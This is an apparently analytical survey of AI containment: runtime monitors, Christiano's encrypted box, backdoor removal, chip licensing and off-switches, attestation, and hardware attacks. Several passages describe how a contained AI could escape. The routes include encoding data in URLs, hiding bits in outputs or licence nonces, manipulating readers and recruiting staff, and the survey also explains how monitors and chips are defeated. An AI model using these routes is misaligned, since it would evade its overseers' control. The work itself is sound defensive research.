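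Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, rules for which every violation occurs at a definite point and cannot be undone by later good behaviour. His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs just two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks every attempt to send in the second state.

Access rules are safety properties, since a violation ends with a specific forbidden operation. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is also a safety property, but "nobody waits forever" is not, because any wait might still end. Secrecy is not one either, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A monitor can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks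 every harmless message sent after a read.

This approach avoids the halting problem for prohibitions. The monitor can let the Goldbach program search indefinitely. If the program ever tries to open every breaker, the monitor adds up the households affected and blocks the command, and nobody has to settle the conjecture. This is the best answer to Alfonseca and colleagues, because the monitor can prevent the harm without having to predict whether the program will attempt it.

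But the monitor must be able to stop what it observes. Basin et al. (2012) refine Schneider's result by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. A monitor can observe time passing but can't stop it, so a monitor that can only block actions can't make anyone meet a ten-second deadline. The monitor must also be able to recognise a violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes that a rule against sending personal data depends on whether a message contains any, which only a fallible judge can evaluate. Strict enforcement relies on tests that give exact answers, so enforcement of a rule like this one can at most bound the risk of a violation, under stated statistical assumptions.

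David and colleagues find similar limits for their contracts. If an agent can download new tools, no test can decide for every tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. They recommend confining each new tool in a sandbox where all its actions reach the monitor, which makes the test unnecessary. They also point out that a monitor has to treat two actions alike if it can't distinguish them. It therefore misses secrets hidden in permitted requests, and it can't enforce a rule about intent, because a benign agent and a hostile one can perform the same actions.

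### Whether structural enforcement escapes Rice's theorem

McCann claims in *The Two Boundaries* that his kind of gate works at a level where Rice's theorem does not apply. In his design, a program may compute anything but cannot act directly. It must issue a directive, a finite piece of data that describes the intended action. The gate checks the directive against the policy without analysing the program, and carries out the action only if the directive complies.

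The claim is correct for each individual decision, because Rice's theorem concerns the behaviour of arbitrary programs, and comparing a number of households with 50,000 is simple arithmetic. But the same is true of any monitor that holds a requested action back and inspects it, as McCann's own gate does. He therefore goes too far when he says that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will violate a policy. This is true only of a monitor that must predict the action.

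In his more modest follow-up, *Intent-Driven Computing*, McCann (2026) concedes that simple tests on finite data are trivially decidable and says his contribution is designing systems so that everything passes through such tests. He has a machine-checked proof that programs in his language cannot bypass the gate, because only one of the language's formal rules carries out actions and that rule requires the gate's approval. The proof covers only the language, so the runtime, operating system and chips underneath must also provide no way around the gate.

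Even if every request goes through the gate, the policy for judging requests can still be hard to write. In one of McCann's examples, an agent reads sensitive records from a database, encodes them in a web address and passes the address to a browsing tool that no filter covers. His design sends the browsing request through the gate, but the gate must still decide whether a long string in the address is a search term or an encoded customer record. Checking that the agent may use the browser isn't enough to tell them apart.

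Rice's theorem can also apply again when an action installs code. Suppose the directive is to install a script on a substation's computer. The gate can check whether the agent has permission to install scripts, but no general test can determine what the script will do. Either the script's actions must pass through a gate too, or the gate must refuse scripts it can't prove safe. McCann's claim therefore holds for actions whose harm is visible in the request itself, and opening a breaker is close to an ideal example.

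### Removing a backdoor that nobody can find

Cryptography can also defeat detection. In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard hardness assumptions, a developer can give some machine-learning models backdoors that no feasible test can detect.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being found. In its example, the US tax authority buys a model that flags fraudulent returns with 90% accuracy. The seller has built in a secret way to get any return approved, for instance by changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", and charges tax evaders to tell them what to change. The authority can't find the backdoor by inspecting the model, but it may still be able to remove it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are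 none.

The method builds on an idea from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 37 + 45, the procedure picks a random number, say 20, and has the program compute 37 + 20, 45 − 20, and the sum of the two results. If all three answers are right, the result is 57 + 25 = 82. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with fresh random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. Corrupting the program's answer to 37 + 45 in particular would hardly matter, because the procedure almost never uses that answer directly.

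Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. They query the model at random points chosen so that its answers combine into the answer for the original input. Each point alone looks like an ordinary input, on which the model is usually accurate. An older defence, randomized smoothing, queries the model at points near the input instead, so an attacker can defeat it by corrupting that whole neighbourhood. The new method guarantees predictions that are essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor, and that are accurate on average but not necessarily right in every case.

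For the guarantee to hold, the buyer need not trust the seller but must know that the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. The buyer also needs a sample of correctly labelled cases to check that the model is accurate on average.

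Nobody has shown that tax fraud has the required structure. The current on each line of a power grid comes closer, because engineers often approximate it as a linear function of the power each station supplies. A model that predicts those currents might therefore qualify. Nobody knows of a function simple enough to use for a model that writes the grid operator's emergency plans.

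## Running the AI under encryption

A gate inspects the actions an AI requests. But the computer running the AI also affects its surroundings in ways that bypass the gate, through heat, radio emissions and the timing of its work, and nobody can list every way a superintelligent system might exploit these effects. Homomorphic encryption offers a way to close all these channels at once. The AI runs as encrypted data on a computer that can't decrypt it.

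### Arithmetic on unreadable numbers

In a toy version, the secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit, the owner picks a small number, called the noise, that is even for 0 and odd for 1, and adds a random multiple of the key. A 1 might become 5 + 12 × 101 = 1,217, and a 0 might become 4 + 9 × 101 = 913. To decrypt, the owner divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

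Someone without the key can still calculate with these numbers. The sum, 2,130, leaves a remainder of 9, which is odd and so decrypts to 1, the right answer for 1 + 0. The product, 1,111,121, leaves a remainder of 20, which decrypts to 0, the right answer for 1 × 0. Whoever did the arithmetic has learned neither the inputs nor the results. (Numbers this small are easy to crack, so real schemes use enormously larger ones.)

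Adding and multiplying bits is enough to run any program, if 1 + 1 counts as 0. But these operations increase the noise. Multiplying the product by itself should give 0 again, but the noise is now 20 × 20 = 400, which is larger than the key. Dividing by the key leaves a remainder of 97, so the owner incorrectly reads a 1.

Cryptographers had wanted a scheme without this limit since 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first one in 2009. His method uses decryption to remove noise. The owner encrypts the secret key under a second key and gives the result to the computer. The computer runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data, without seeing the key, and obtains a new encryption of the same bit with less noise. If the procedure is simple enough to finish before its own noise grows too large, the computer can repeat this step, called bootstrapping, any number of times. A scheme that can run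 any program on encrypted data is called fully homomorphic encryption (FHE). Its security depends on a hardness assumption, which in Gentry's scheme is about lattices.

### Christiano's box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed using FHE to imprison a superintelligence, which he calls Hal. Hal's makers don't trust it, but they hope it can design a "friendly" AI, one that is safe for humanity. They proceed as follows:

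1. They encrypt Hal's code and all the data it needs, and keep the secret key well away from the computer.
2. The computer runs the encrypted code for a fixed time. Hal can read the data and think, but everything it writes is encrypted.
3. Hal writes the code of a new AI to an output channel, and the operators delete Hal.
4. A small program, the arbiter, tests under encryption whether the new AI is friendly. The result is one encrypted bit.
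5. The key holder decrypts that bit. If the new AI failed, the key holder decrypts nothing else.
6. If it passed, the computer runs the new AI, still encrypted, and the key holder decrypts only what that AI outputs.

The same procedure works for a more modest request, such as a mathematical problem whose answer the arbiter can check.

Until step 5, Hal cannot have any readable influence on the outside world. If it could signal by making the processor run hotter, anyone with a thermometer could distinguish an encrypted Hal from an encrypted program that does nothing, and would have broken the encryption scheme. One commenter suggested that Hal might send Morse code by pausing. Christiano replied that an encrypted computation has no way to pause, since the computer carries out the same additions and multiplications whatever the numbers mean. Lampson doubted in 1973 that anyone could list every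 covert channel, but this scheme doesn't require such a list. The computer can even be badly built, as long as the secret key is kept elsewhere.

However, the operators can't see how Hal reasons either, so they can't tell whether it is working, is plotting or has given up. Since they can't catch it by monitoring its reasoning, the arbiter has to be right the first time.

The server must also actually run the arbiter. In their paper on *Cerium*, a system for encrypted AI, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that FHE keeps data confidential but doesn't by itself guarantee that the server computed the right thing. In Christiano's box, an intruder on the server would need only the public key to encrypt "passed" and substitute it for the arbiter's verdict. The key holder would then release something that nobody had tested.

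### What the commenters objected to

The discussion under the post was mostly about what happens once something leaves the box. One commenter proposed that Hal write a textbook on friendly AI for humans to study. Christiano thought this far too dangerous, because the book could take over its readers' minds and make them write an equally harmful one for the next readers. He preferred questions with a single answer that a program can verify. If several answers are correct, Hal can influence the world by choosing among them, and a message of *n* bits gives it up to 2ⁿ choices. A 65,536-bit message holds 8,192 characters, plenty for a persuasive argument. Even when only one answer is correct, Hal can refuse to give it, perhaps so that its makers will try again with a similar AI and more resources.

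The box is therefore much better suited to an AI that answers a single question than to an AI that runs a power grid. The grid AI has to send commands out of the box all day, and each command could carry a hidden bit.

Other commenters thought the test assumed the hard part was already solved. One of them, apparently Yudkowsky, considered it very unlikely that people would ever be able to build a hostile superintelligence and verify a friendly AI it designed, yet be unable to build a friendly one directly. Another compared the idea to space suits for horses, which nobody made because by the time people could reach the Moon they had electric rovers. Christiano answered that Hal could supply a proof along with the new AI, and the arbiter would only have to check it. Proof-carrying code divides the work in the same way, and this approach looks more practical now than it did in 2010. But someone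 must first define "friendly" formally, and a better prover doesn't help with that. Christiano added a note to the post agreeing that certification is probably incredibly difficult and presenting the box as a general way to quarantine dangerous code.

Adding more arbiters may not help much. If two arbiters each have an exploitable flaw with probability 0.5, and the flaws are independent, Hal can still fool both with probability 0.25. As one commenter objected, nobody would know how to establish that the flaws were independent.

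Someone might also break the encryption. Christiano argued that Hal's intelligence doesn't matter if the underlying problem really is hard: "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right." He could not prove that he was right, and the evidence has since become more mixed. The cryptographer Matthew Green was hopeful in July 2026, writing in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that, in the best case, AI cryptanalysis will give people real confidence in the problems that survive it. But the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published that November lowered the company's own long-term confidence in structured lattices, which CKKS, the scheme behind most encrypted AI today, relies on. It would be wise to see which problems survive before relying on encryption to contain a dangerous AI.

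If the encryption were broken, the proof of containment would no longer hold, and an outsider might read whatever Hal wrote. The break would not free Hal immediately, because Hal never sees its own ciphertext or the random numbers used to produce it.

Christiano later said that he still thinks the cryptography is fine, but that he no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting.

### Perfect secrecy with three computers

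The hardness assumption can be removed, but with a tradeoff. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly ai* (2026) describes an initial plan to use a quantum encryption scheme by Min Liang that was supposed to provide perfect secrecy. It then reports what appears to be a flaw in the scheme, which Liang has not confirmed. The new plan uses secure multi-party computation, which dates from the 1980s and runs on ordinary computers. The operator splits Hal among three computers instead of encrypting it for one.

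Suppose the secret is the number 5. The operator draws a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, say *y* = 5 + 3*x*, and gives each computer one point on it. The first receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 8, the second receives 11 and the third 14. Any two computers could reconstruct the line and find the 5. One computer alone learns nothing, because lines through its single point can cross the axis anywhere. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, so that each share is perfectly random.)

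A second secret, 2, with the line *y* = 2 + 4*x*, gives the shares 6, 10 and 14. If each computer adds its two shares, the results are 14, 21 and 28. These lie on a line that crosses the axis at 7, the sum of the secrets. If each computer multiplies its shares, the results are 48, 110 and 196. These lie on a parabola that crosses the axis at 10, the correct product, but it takes three points to determine a parabola. The computers must exchange messages to turn the parabola back into a line before they can go on multiplying.

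No single computer can leak anything about Hal, even to an observer with unlimited computing power, but two computers together can leak everything. The author therefore recommends putting them at least a kilometre apart, each in a highly secure building with a Faraday cage, with one protected wire between each pair. A signal takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and a 3 GHz processor core completes about 10,000 cycles in that time. The computers can exchange messages for many independent multiplications at once, but a multiplication that depends on another's result must wait for it.

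The demonstration ran the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, only three times slower than normal, but the program kept all three sets of shares close together, so this figure doesn't include any delay from distance. The protocol also assumes that all three sites follow the rules and keep their shares to themselves. Even perfect secrecy does not address problems with the arbiter or the output, which worried most of Christiano's critics.

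### The cost of encrypting a language model

Critics of cryptographic boxes estimate that fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) multiplies the computation a program needs by 1,000 to 1,000,000. In 2010 Christiano guessed that the cryptography of the time would make a program a couple of billion times slower, even on dedicated hardware, and that good researchers might eventually reduce this factor to 100.

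Recent measurements support the critics' range. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) ran an encrypted version of Llama-3-8B, a small 8-billion-parameter language model, on GPU hardware at just under 100 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). Without encryption, a data-centre GPU produces very roughly 100 tokens a second for one user, so the overhead is around 10,000-fold. It is higher still compared with a GPU that serves many users at once and produces thousands of tokens a second. Jayashankar and colleagues needed 43 seconds on several GPUs just to process a prompt for the same model.

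A real box would need more computation than these two systems, which encrypt the user's query but leave the model's parameters readable. That would still hide what the AI is thinking, but anyone with access to the server could copy the AI and run it outside the box. Each multiplication takes more computation when the parameters are encrypted too. The box also has to choose every token and feed it back into the model without decrypting it, which is difficult because a program can't simply look up an encrypted word in a table. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to arrange the vocabulary so that words with similar meanings are neighbours and small numerical errors do less damage.

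Suppose a large model has a trillion parameters, 125 times as many as Llama-3-8B, and computing time grows in proportion to size. At Yu and colleagues' speed, each token would take about three and a half hours, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take four years. More hardware would shorten this, but only as far as the work can be divided. Many large models reduce computation by using a small part of their parameters for each token. An encrypted model can't do this, because skipping the rest would reveal which part was used.

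Encrypted inference also requires a lot of memory. Jayashankar and colleagues report that it takes 112 terabytes for Llama-3-8B before compression, which suggests 14,000 terabytes for the larger model. They reduce the requirement by a factor of 100 by exploiting regularities in the readable parameters, but properly encrypted parameters look random and would have no such regularities.

Specialised chips would give only a limited further speedup. On smaller tasks, Jayashankar and colleagues' GPUs took at most 4.4 times as long as the best published designs for FHE chips. If the same ratio held for Llama-3-8B, the best chip design would cut the 43 seconds to about 10. *FHECore* (2026) instead proposes changing the design of the GPU.

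All these figures are for running a finished model. If the AI might already be dangerous during training, its developers would have to encrypt the training as well. A training run that normally costs $100 million would then cost between $100 billion and $100 trillion at the critics' estimate, which is more than any company with competitors would voluntarily pay.

### Whoever can decrypt

If the box worked, whoever held the decryption key would decide whether and when the world gets anything from a superintelligence. Critics argue that this concentration of power could be about as dangerous as a misaligned AI. They also argue that improving the box makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer ways to reach the AI without going through the key holder.

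The arbiter constrains Hal but not the key holder, who can decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity or use the AI in secret for private purposes. Outsiders couldn't detect this by inspecting the computer, because they would see only ciphertext. Christiano hoped to destroy the original key and keep a restricted one that opens only approved outputs, but he had no finished design for it.

Several countries or institutions could instead split the key, so that some minimum number of them must agree before anyone can decrypt anything. This adds little computation, because they need the key only at the end. If they also want to share the running of the AI, so that no single party controls it, the critics expect it to require roughly another 100 times as much computation. On the same hardware, the answer that took four years would then take 400.

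## Chips that refuse unlicensed work, and the trust placed in them

Chip licensing controls whether a computer runs at all but leaves the AI readable, whereas a cryptographic box hides the AI from the computer that runs it. A licensed chip works only while it has a valid licence, a short signed file that permits a set amount of computation. The chip halts when that allowance runs out. This could constrain any advanced AI, because such systems need thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, TSMC, manufactures almost all advanced processors.

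### Offline licensing

The simplest version needs only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a licence with three entries: the chip's ID, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. Its example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 GHz would use up in about a week. The regulator signs the licence, and the owner can load it onto the chip without connecting the chip to the internet, which is why the licensing is called "offline".

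The chip then works as follows:

1. At startup, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware.
2. It checks the regulator's signature on the licence, the chip ID, and whether the licence number is higher than every number it has already used.
3. It stores the new number in memory that can only count upwards, and adds the permitted cycles to its allowance.
4. It reduces the allowance as it works. At zero, it halts and looks for another licence.

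A licence must include the chip ID so that it can't run thousands of chips, and a licence number so that it can't be reused on the same chip forever. Older firmware that lacks the licence check still has a valid signature, so the chip must also reject any firmware version below a stored minimum, much as the grid controller rejects outdated rules.

A regulator can stop a stolen chip without finding it, by issuing no more licences for it. But the regulator has to know about the theft, or a smuggler could keep applying in the original buyer's name. If an AI turned out to be dangerous, regulators could withhold licences from everyone, though chips with a week's allowance would keep running for up to a week. Owners might also stockpile licences in advance, so Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms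 for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a chip with an expired licence could keep running at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely.

Petrie estimated in 2024 that existing chips could support licence checks within a year, and Nvidia's H100 appears to have the necessary security features. The main weakness is physical tampering. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), disturbing a chip's power supply at the right moment can make it accept unsigned firmware, which replaces the firmware containing the licence check.

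### Embedded off-switches

Firmware licensing fails if an attacker defeats one check. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes building thousands of separate checks into each future chip. Each check is performed by a "security block", which generates a nonce (a random number used once) and accepts only a licence signed for that nonce. The block's allowance of operations starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation.

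Each block also performs a small function that the chip needs, such as routing data, so destroying the block destroys that function too. To use the chip, an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging it, whereas attackers usually need only one vulnerability. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use around 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip like the H100.

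Manufacturers would hardwire the regulator's public key into the blocks. This leaves no secret on the chip to steal, but nobody could replace the key or the signature scheme later. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures. If Filippo Valsorda is right that the attack Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 breaks them, anyone with that attack could calculate the regulator's private key and license every such chip for as long as it works.

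Petrie suggests mixing designs to guard against surprises of this kind. Some blocks could use post-quantum signatures, others a secret AES key, and others no cryptography. The chip would need every block in order to work, so an attacker would have to defeat every design.

The block without cryptography contains 10,000 random bits, and the regulator has a copy. Each nonce selects 50 of them. After about 100 licences over five years, an eavesdropper would know at most half of the bits and would have to guess around 25 of each 50. Petrie calculates that 2²⁵ guesses at one per second take about a year. This may be an overestimate, because some nonces select mostly bits the attacker already knows. If restarting the block produces a new nonce after each wrong guess, the average number of attempts falls to (4/3)⁵⁰, or about 1.8 million, which would take three weeks.

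An off-switch of this kind also opens a channel out of the data centre. Each round of licensing sends out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers, called nonces, and Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about leaks. An AI that took over the software collecting the nonces could replace some of them with encrypted text. The affected blocks would get no valid licence, but 10 kilobytes can hold more than 300 secret keys of 256 bits.

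### Rules about the kind of work

A licence to run a set number of operations covers weather forecasting and training a dangerous AI alike. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to enforce finer rules. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor monitors the chip's work and, depending on its settings, either issues signed certificates about it or blocks anything that breaks the rules.

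In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs on more than 1,000 chips. Each guarantee processor would encrypt its chip's outgoing data and give the key only to approved partners, so a 1,001st chip could not read the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take roughly 3% of an H100's computing power. Encrypting its memory traffic as well would take about 11%.

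Rules about the number of chips or operations are easy to state, but these numbers are a crude measure of danger. Finer rules are harder to check, because one chip's share of a forbidden training run may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors would have to combine information from many chips, and somebody would still have to specify which combinations count as violations.

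| Design | What it prevents | What it only reports | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Using a chip beyond its licence | Which firmware is installed, and which licences the chip has used | Design for existing chips |
| Embedded off-switches | The same, with more resistance to physical attack | Nothing in the basic design | Design for future chips |
| FlexHEG for verification | Nothing | Whether past work followed the rules | Concept with a partial prototype |
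| FlexHEG for enforcement | Work that breaks the programmed rules | Whether past work followed the rules | Concept |

None of these designs is close to widespread use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEGs "conceptual", although Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that rates on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because there are no functional prototypes. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEGs would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, which means between 2030 and 2034 if work started in late 2026.

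### Measured boot and attestation

A regulator who demands proof that a chip has the right firmware needs attestation, and so does the family that entrusts its passport to the Airlock. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The chip starts with a small program that the manufacturer fixed in its circuits.
2. Before handing over to the next program, this one calculates the next program's hash and adds it to a register.
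3. Each later program does the same for its successor. The chip never overwrites the register. It replaces the old value with Hash(old value, new hash), so the final value depends on every program and on their order.
4. A remote party sends a random number. The chip signs this number and the register value with a private key that it keeps inside.
5. The remote party checks the signature, uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the register value with the expected one.

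The first three steps are called measured boot, which records whatever software loads and lets it run. The secure boot in Wang and colleagues' controller instead refuses to run unsigned software. Measured boot helps prevent violations only if something else depends on the result, such as a server that releases a decryption key only after a successful attestation.

A trusted execution environment protects software while it runs. The processor encrypts the software's memory with keys that the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines) and the rest of the machine never receive. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia extends the protection to GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the system encrypts the links between processors, and the GPU releases its session keys only after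 attestation succeeds.

Such an environment protects its contents from the rest of the machine, so it is a good place for a gate. A dangerous AI doesn't belong inside, because its operators could not see its reasoning, as with Christiano's box.

Attestation also leaves gaps. Like a signature, it doesn't show whether the software has bugs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that customers who rent several connected Blackwell GPUs can't yet verify the program that manages the switch between them, or the switch's routing tables. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of AI models, assumes that Intel's and Nvidia's hardware works correctly. Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner can always run different software without built-in checks, so attestation alone can only document compliance, not enforce it.

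### Attacks that need physical access

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermined this hardware by exploiting the wires between a processor and its memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | A $50 device | Can read and alter protected data, and insert backdoors |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | A device on the memory connection | Can read protected data without leaving a sign |
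| TEE.fail | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through them, Nvidia's GPU protection | Less than $1,000 of equipment | Can extract secret keys, including attestation keys |

Losing an attestation key is worse than losing ordinary data, because anyone with a copy can sign a false statement about which software a machine is running, and the remote party cannot tell that it is false. The TEE.fail researchers extracted such keys from fully updated machines. According to The Hacker News (2025), they also showed how an attacker could use them to run AI workloads without the protections that Nvidia's system is supposed to guarantee. A developer could use the same method to deceive a regulator about a training run.

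Battering RAM is possible partly because Intel's and AMD's designs omit a freshness check, which would confirm that memory returned the latest data and not an old copy. The companies left it out so they could protect more memory. The researchers therefore think a real defence needs a fundamental redesign, The Hacker News (2025) reports.

Intel and AMD regard such attacks as outside their threat models. SecurityWeek reports that neither company appeared concerned about Battering RAM, because it requires physical access. SC Media reports that neither plans to issue mitigations for TEE.fail, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also gives physical access as the reason. AMD's position is consistent with what it promised, but customers who expected the chips to protect them from the owner of the building may be surprised.

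Newer hardware hasn't solved the problem. On 22 October 2025 the instrument maker Keysight (2025) wrote that Battering RAM and WireTap did not directly apply to Intel TDX or to machines with DDR5, the latest type of memory. Six days later another attack, TEE.fail, worked against both. In 2026 DDRop worked against TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, and The Hacker News (2026) again points to the missing freshness guarantee.

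### Faults that software can trigger

An AI in a data centre might persuade a technician to attach a $50 device to a server, but it can run programs itself, and some programs cause physical faults. Memory chips store bits as electrical charges. Rowhammer attacks read the same cells so often that neighbouring cells lose charge and a bit flips. If the bit belongs to the table that controls which memory a program may use, the attacking program can give itself access to the whole machine.

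In 2026, researchers showed that Rowhammer, long known on ordinary processors, is also a serious threat to Nvidia graphics cards. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that start on the GPU and take control of the host computer. Both require a memory protection called IOMMU to be off, which is the default. A third attack, *GPUBreach* (2026), can tamper with AI models and steal cryptographic keys, though the paper's reviewers noted that it demonstrates the complete attack on only one GPU.

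Nvidia had advised owners to switch on error correction, which repairs flipped bits. In August 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto defeated that defence too. Their attack, GPUThor, lets a program without special privileges take over the host computer, and it works on four workstation cards. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August and that the researchers planned to release their code on 15 November.

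These attacks don't show that an AI could take over the machines it normally runs on. The four cards use a different type of memory from the large accelerators in data centres. According to Kaspersky, the researchers believe the technique could in theory work on newer accelerators too. Evidence about data-centre hardware is more limited. *PAGE404* (2026) found that information leaks between supposedly isolated users of Nvidia's Grace Hopper, but its reviewers wanted stronger attacks, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs.

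Software attacks have also broken trusted execution environments. Two attacks called Heracles and Relocate-Vote let a malicious hypervisor extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines, and AMD released mitigations. In 2025 Google discovered that AMD processors used an insecure hash function when checking signatures on microcode, the chip's innermost software. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, this flaw allowed an attacker to load malicious microcode.

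For containing a remote AI, these software attacks are more worrying than the physical ones. Rowhammer falls within Wang and colleagues' threat model, and their best defence against it is to keep the AI and the gate on separate machines, because a Rowhammer program has to run on hardware connected to the memory it attacks. Firmware licensing can't provide this separation, since the AI's programs run on the same chip as the licence check. Embedded off-switches are somewhat better protected against Rowhammer because they keep each allowance inside its own security block, not in the memory chips that Rowhammer disturbs.

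### Tamper evidence and tamper response

Tamper-evident hardware shows that somebody has opened it. Inspectors can use seals and cameras, as they do for nuclear materials. This is a form of detection, since a seal doesn't stop an intruder and someone has to check it. Tamper-responsive hardware automatically erases its keys or disables the chip when it senses a breach, before the intruder can get any further.

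The sensor can be a mesh of fine wires in the wall of the enclosure. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh's electrical resistance, and a battery keeps the sensor working when the power is off. Detected tampering may trigger a circuit that blows thousands of microscopic fuses, discharges a capacitor into the chip or, more experimentally, ignites a thin layer of nanothermite, an explosive-like material. Designers can also derive the chip's secret key from the wall's electrical properties, so that damaging the wall destroys the key.

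Tamper evidence is enough to verify a chip's past use if the owner fears getting caught. It can't guarantee future use, because an owner who has decided to leave a treaty openly won't care about a broken seal. Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that promises about future use require tamper response.

The best enclosures protect small cryptographic devices. At the time of Petrie and Aarne's report, four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, had the highest rating under the US standard, and nobody had publicly broken them. AI chips are harder to enclose because one chip can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that carries it away has to pass through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, but can't estimate the cost per chip. That cost matters a lot because an attacker who needs 10,000 chips gains little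 by unlocking ten.

A false alarm in the tamper response could destroy an expensive chip, and anyone able to trigger the response remotely could use it against the chip's owner. The flexHEG proposal therefore separates the tamper mechanism from the guarantee processor and makes the mechanism impossible to trigger from outside.

### The owner and the AI as attackers

Most of these designs are meant to restrain a chip owner who wants to break the rules. That owner can take the chip to a laboratory, ruin a few dozen others for practice and spend years on the problem. The description of a talk at BSides Las Vegas (2025) raises this problem for flexHEGs, warning that an adversary with enough time to image or modify a chip can copy its design and extract its secrets. Such an owner could also use the Battering RAM or TEE.fail attack, either of which costs less than many laptops do.

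When the operator helps contain an AI, it locks the server room, so the AI can reach the licence check only through software. A chip that a state laboratory could unlock in a month might resist this AI indefinitely if the chip's software has no exploitable flaw. The AI's best chance may then be to recruit somebody with a key to the server room. The operator might also decide to bypass the check, for instance to remove a limit that competitors ignore.

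Treaty proposals don't rely on the chips alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines remote deactivation with tamper-proof cameras and inspectors. If these measures can't establish what the chips are doing, the owners must switch them off and inspectors must continuously verify that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think that cutting the power to a monitored facility is reliable even in the worst case. They also note that older chips lack built-in security and would need external measures, which can be applied only to chips that the authorities have found.

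### Trusting the manufacturer

A chip that its owner can't open is also hard for the owner to inspect. The manufacturer, or one dishonest engineer, might have added a circuit that bypasses the licence check or lets someone spy on the owner. Petrie suggests auditing the final design and then dismantling and imaging a random sample of finished chips.

The sample doesn't have to be huge. Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, which is 1% of a production run of a million. If 1% of the chips contain an altered circuit, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. This assumes that the inspectors recognise the alteration when they see it. A larger sample won't help if someone slipped the alteration into the approved design, so that every chip has it.

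Petrie and Aarne hope to make inspection easier by publishing the design of the guarantee processor, which can be small and contain no trade secrets. Another idea is to buy three processors from different manufacturers, give them the same instructions and accept the majority's answer. A single compromised manufacturer then couldn't approve a forbidden computation, though it might find a way to sabotage the chip.

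Even securely manufactured chips depend on the licensing system. An attacker who steals the signing keys can unlock the chips, and if someone destroys every copy of the keys, the chips will never work again. Petrie recommends storing backups in several countries or regions and using different keys for different batches of chips. Long licences would keep hospitals and laboratories running through a network failure, but they would let a dangerous AI keep running for just as long.

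### The dispute over mandated controls

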